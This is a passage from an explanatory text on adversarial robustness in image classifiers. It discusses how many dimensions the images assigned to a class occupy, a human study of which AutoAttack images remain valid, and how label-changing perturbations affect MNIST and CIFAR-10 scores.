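Many images that a network confidently assigns to a class look like noise to people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how large this set of images is. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% sure that it saw, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied:

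d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along direction j. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d is k.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The images the network assigns to a class therefore extend in nearly every direction of pixel space, so almost any photograph may be close to an image that the network assigns to the wrong class.

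Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values of d, but even the most robust had values far above those of real photographs. This correlation doesn't show that a high d causes the vulnerability, because adversarial training could change both. Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances in a simplified model where each class fills an ellipsoid. Even when the ellipsoid extends in all 3,072 directions, a random image is at an L2 distance of about 7 from it (a squared distance of about 50). An attack at 8/255 can move an image by an L2 distance of at most 1.7, so the model explains why classes come closer together but not why such small attacks succeed.

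People and networks can also disagree with the official label after an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each image and rated their confidence. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a picture of another class, which misled most of the people as well as the network.

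Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46% on all the images and 96.46% on the valid ones. The figure for all the images is close to the 90% at which the formulas level off, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible.

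The human study is less conclusive than this agreement suggests. It had only three raters, all from the research team, and they misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images. The attack targeted the network, so an attack designed to fool people could lower their score further. Human accuracy also doesn't set a limit for classifiers. The benchmark counts the original label as correct even when the picture no longer shows it, and the measured distances between classes are large enough that a classifier could give that label every time.

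On MNIST, changes that alter a digit's class can make the score too high instead of too low. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can draw a visible grey stroke on the black background and could, for example, close the top of a 4 so that it looks like a 9. A network that thresholds pixels at 0.5 removes the stroke and still classifies the image as a 4, which the benchmark counts as correct. The work on excessive invariance described earlier produced such digits with larger changes. Some of the 96.34% may therefore reflect insensitivity to changes that people would notice.

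Changes of 8/255 are too faint to redraw a digit, so this problem hardly affects the comparison at the smaller budget. At that budget, the best MNIST network still scores at least about 96%, and the best CIFAR-10 network scores 79% on its valid images. Label-changing attacks therefore account for about six points of the difference, and at least 17 points remain.
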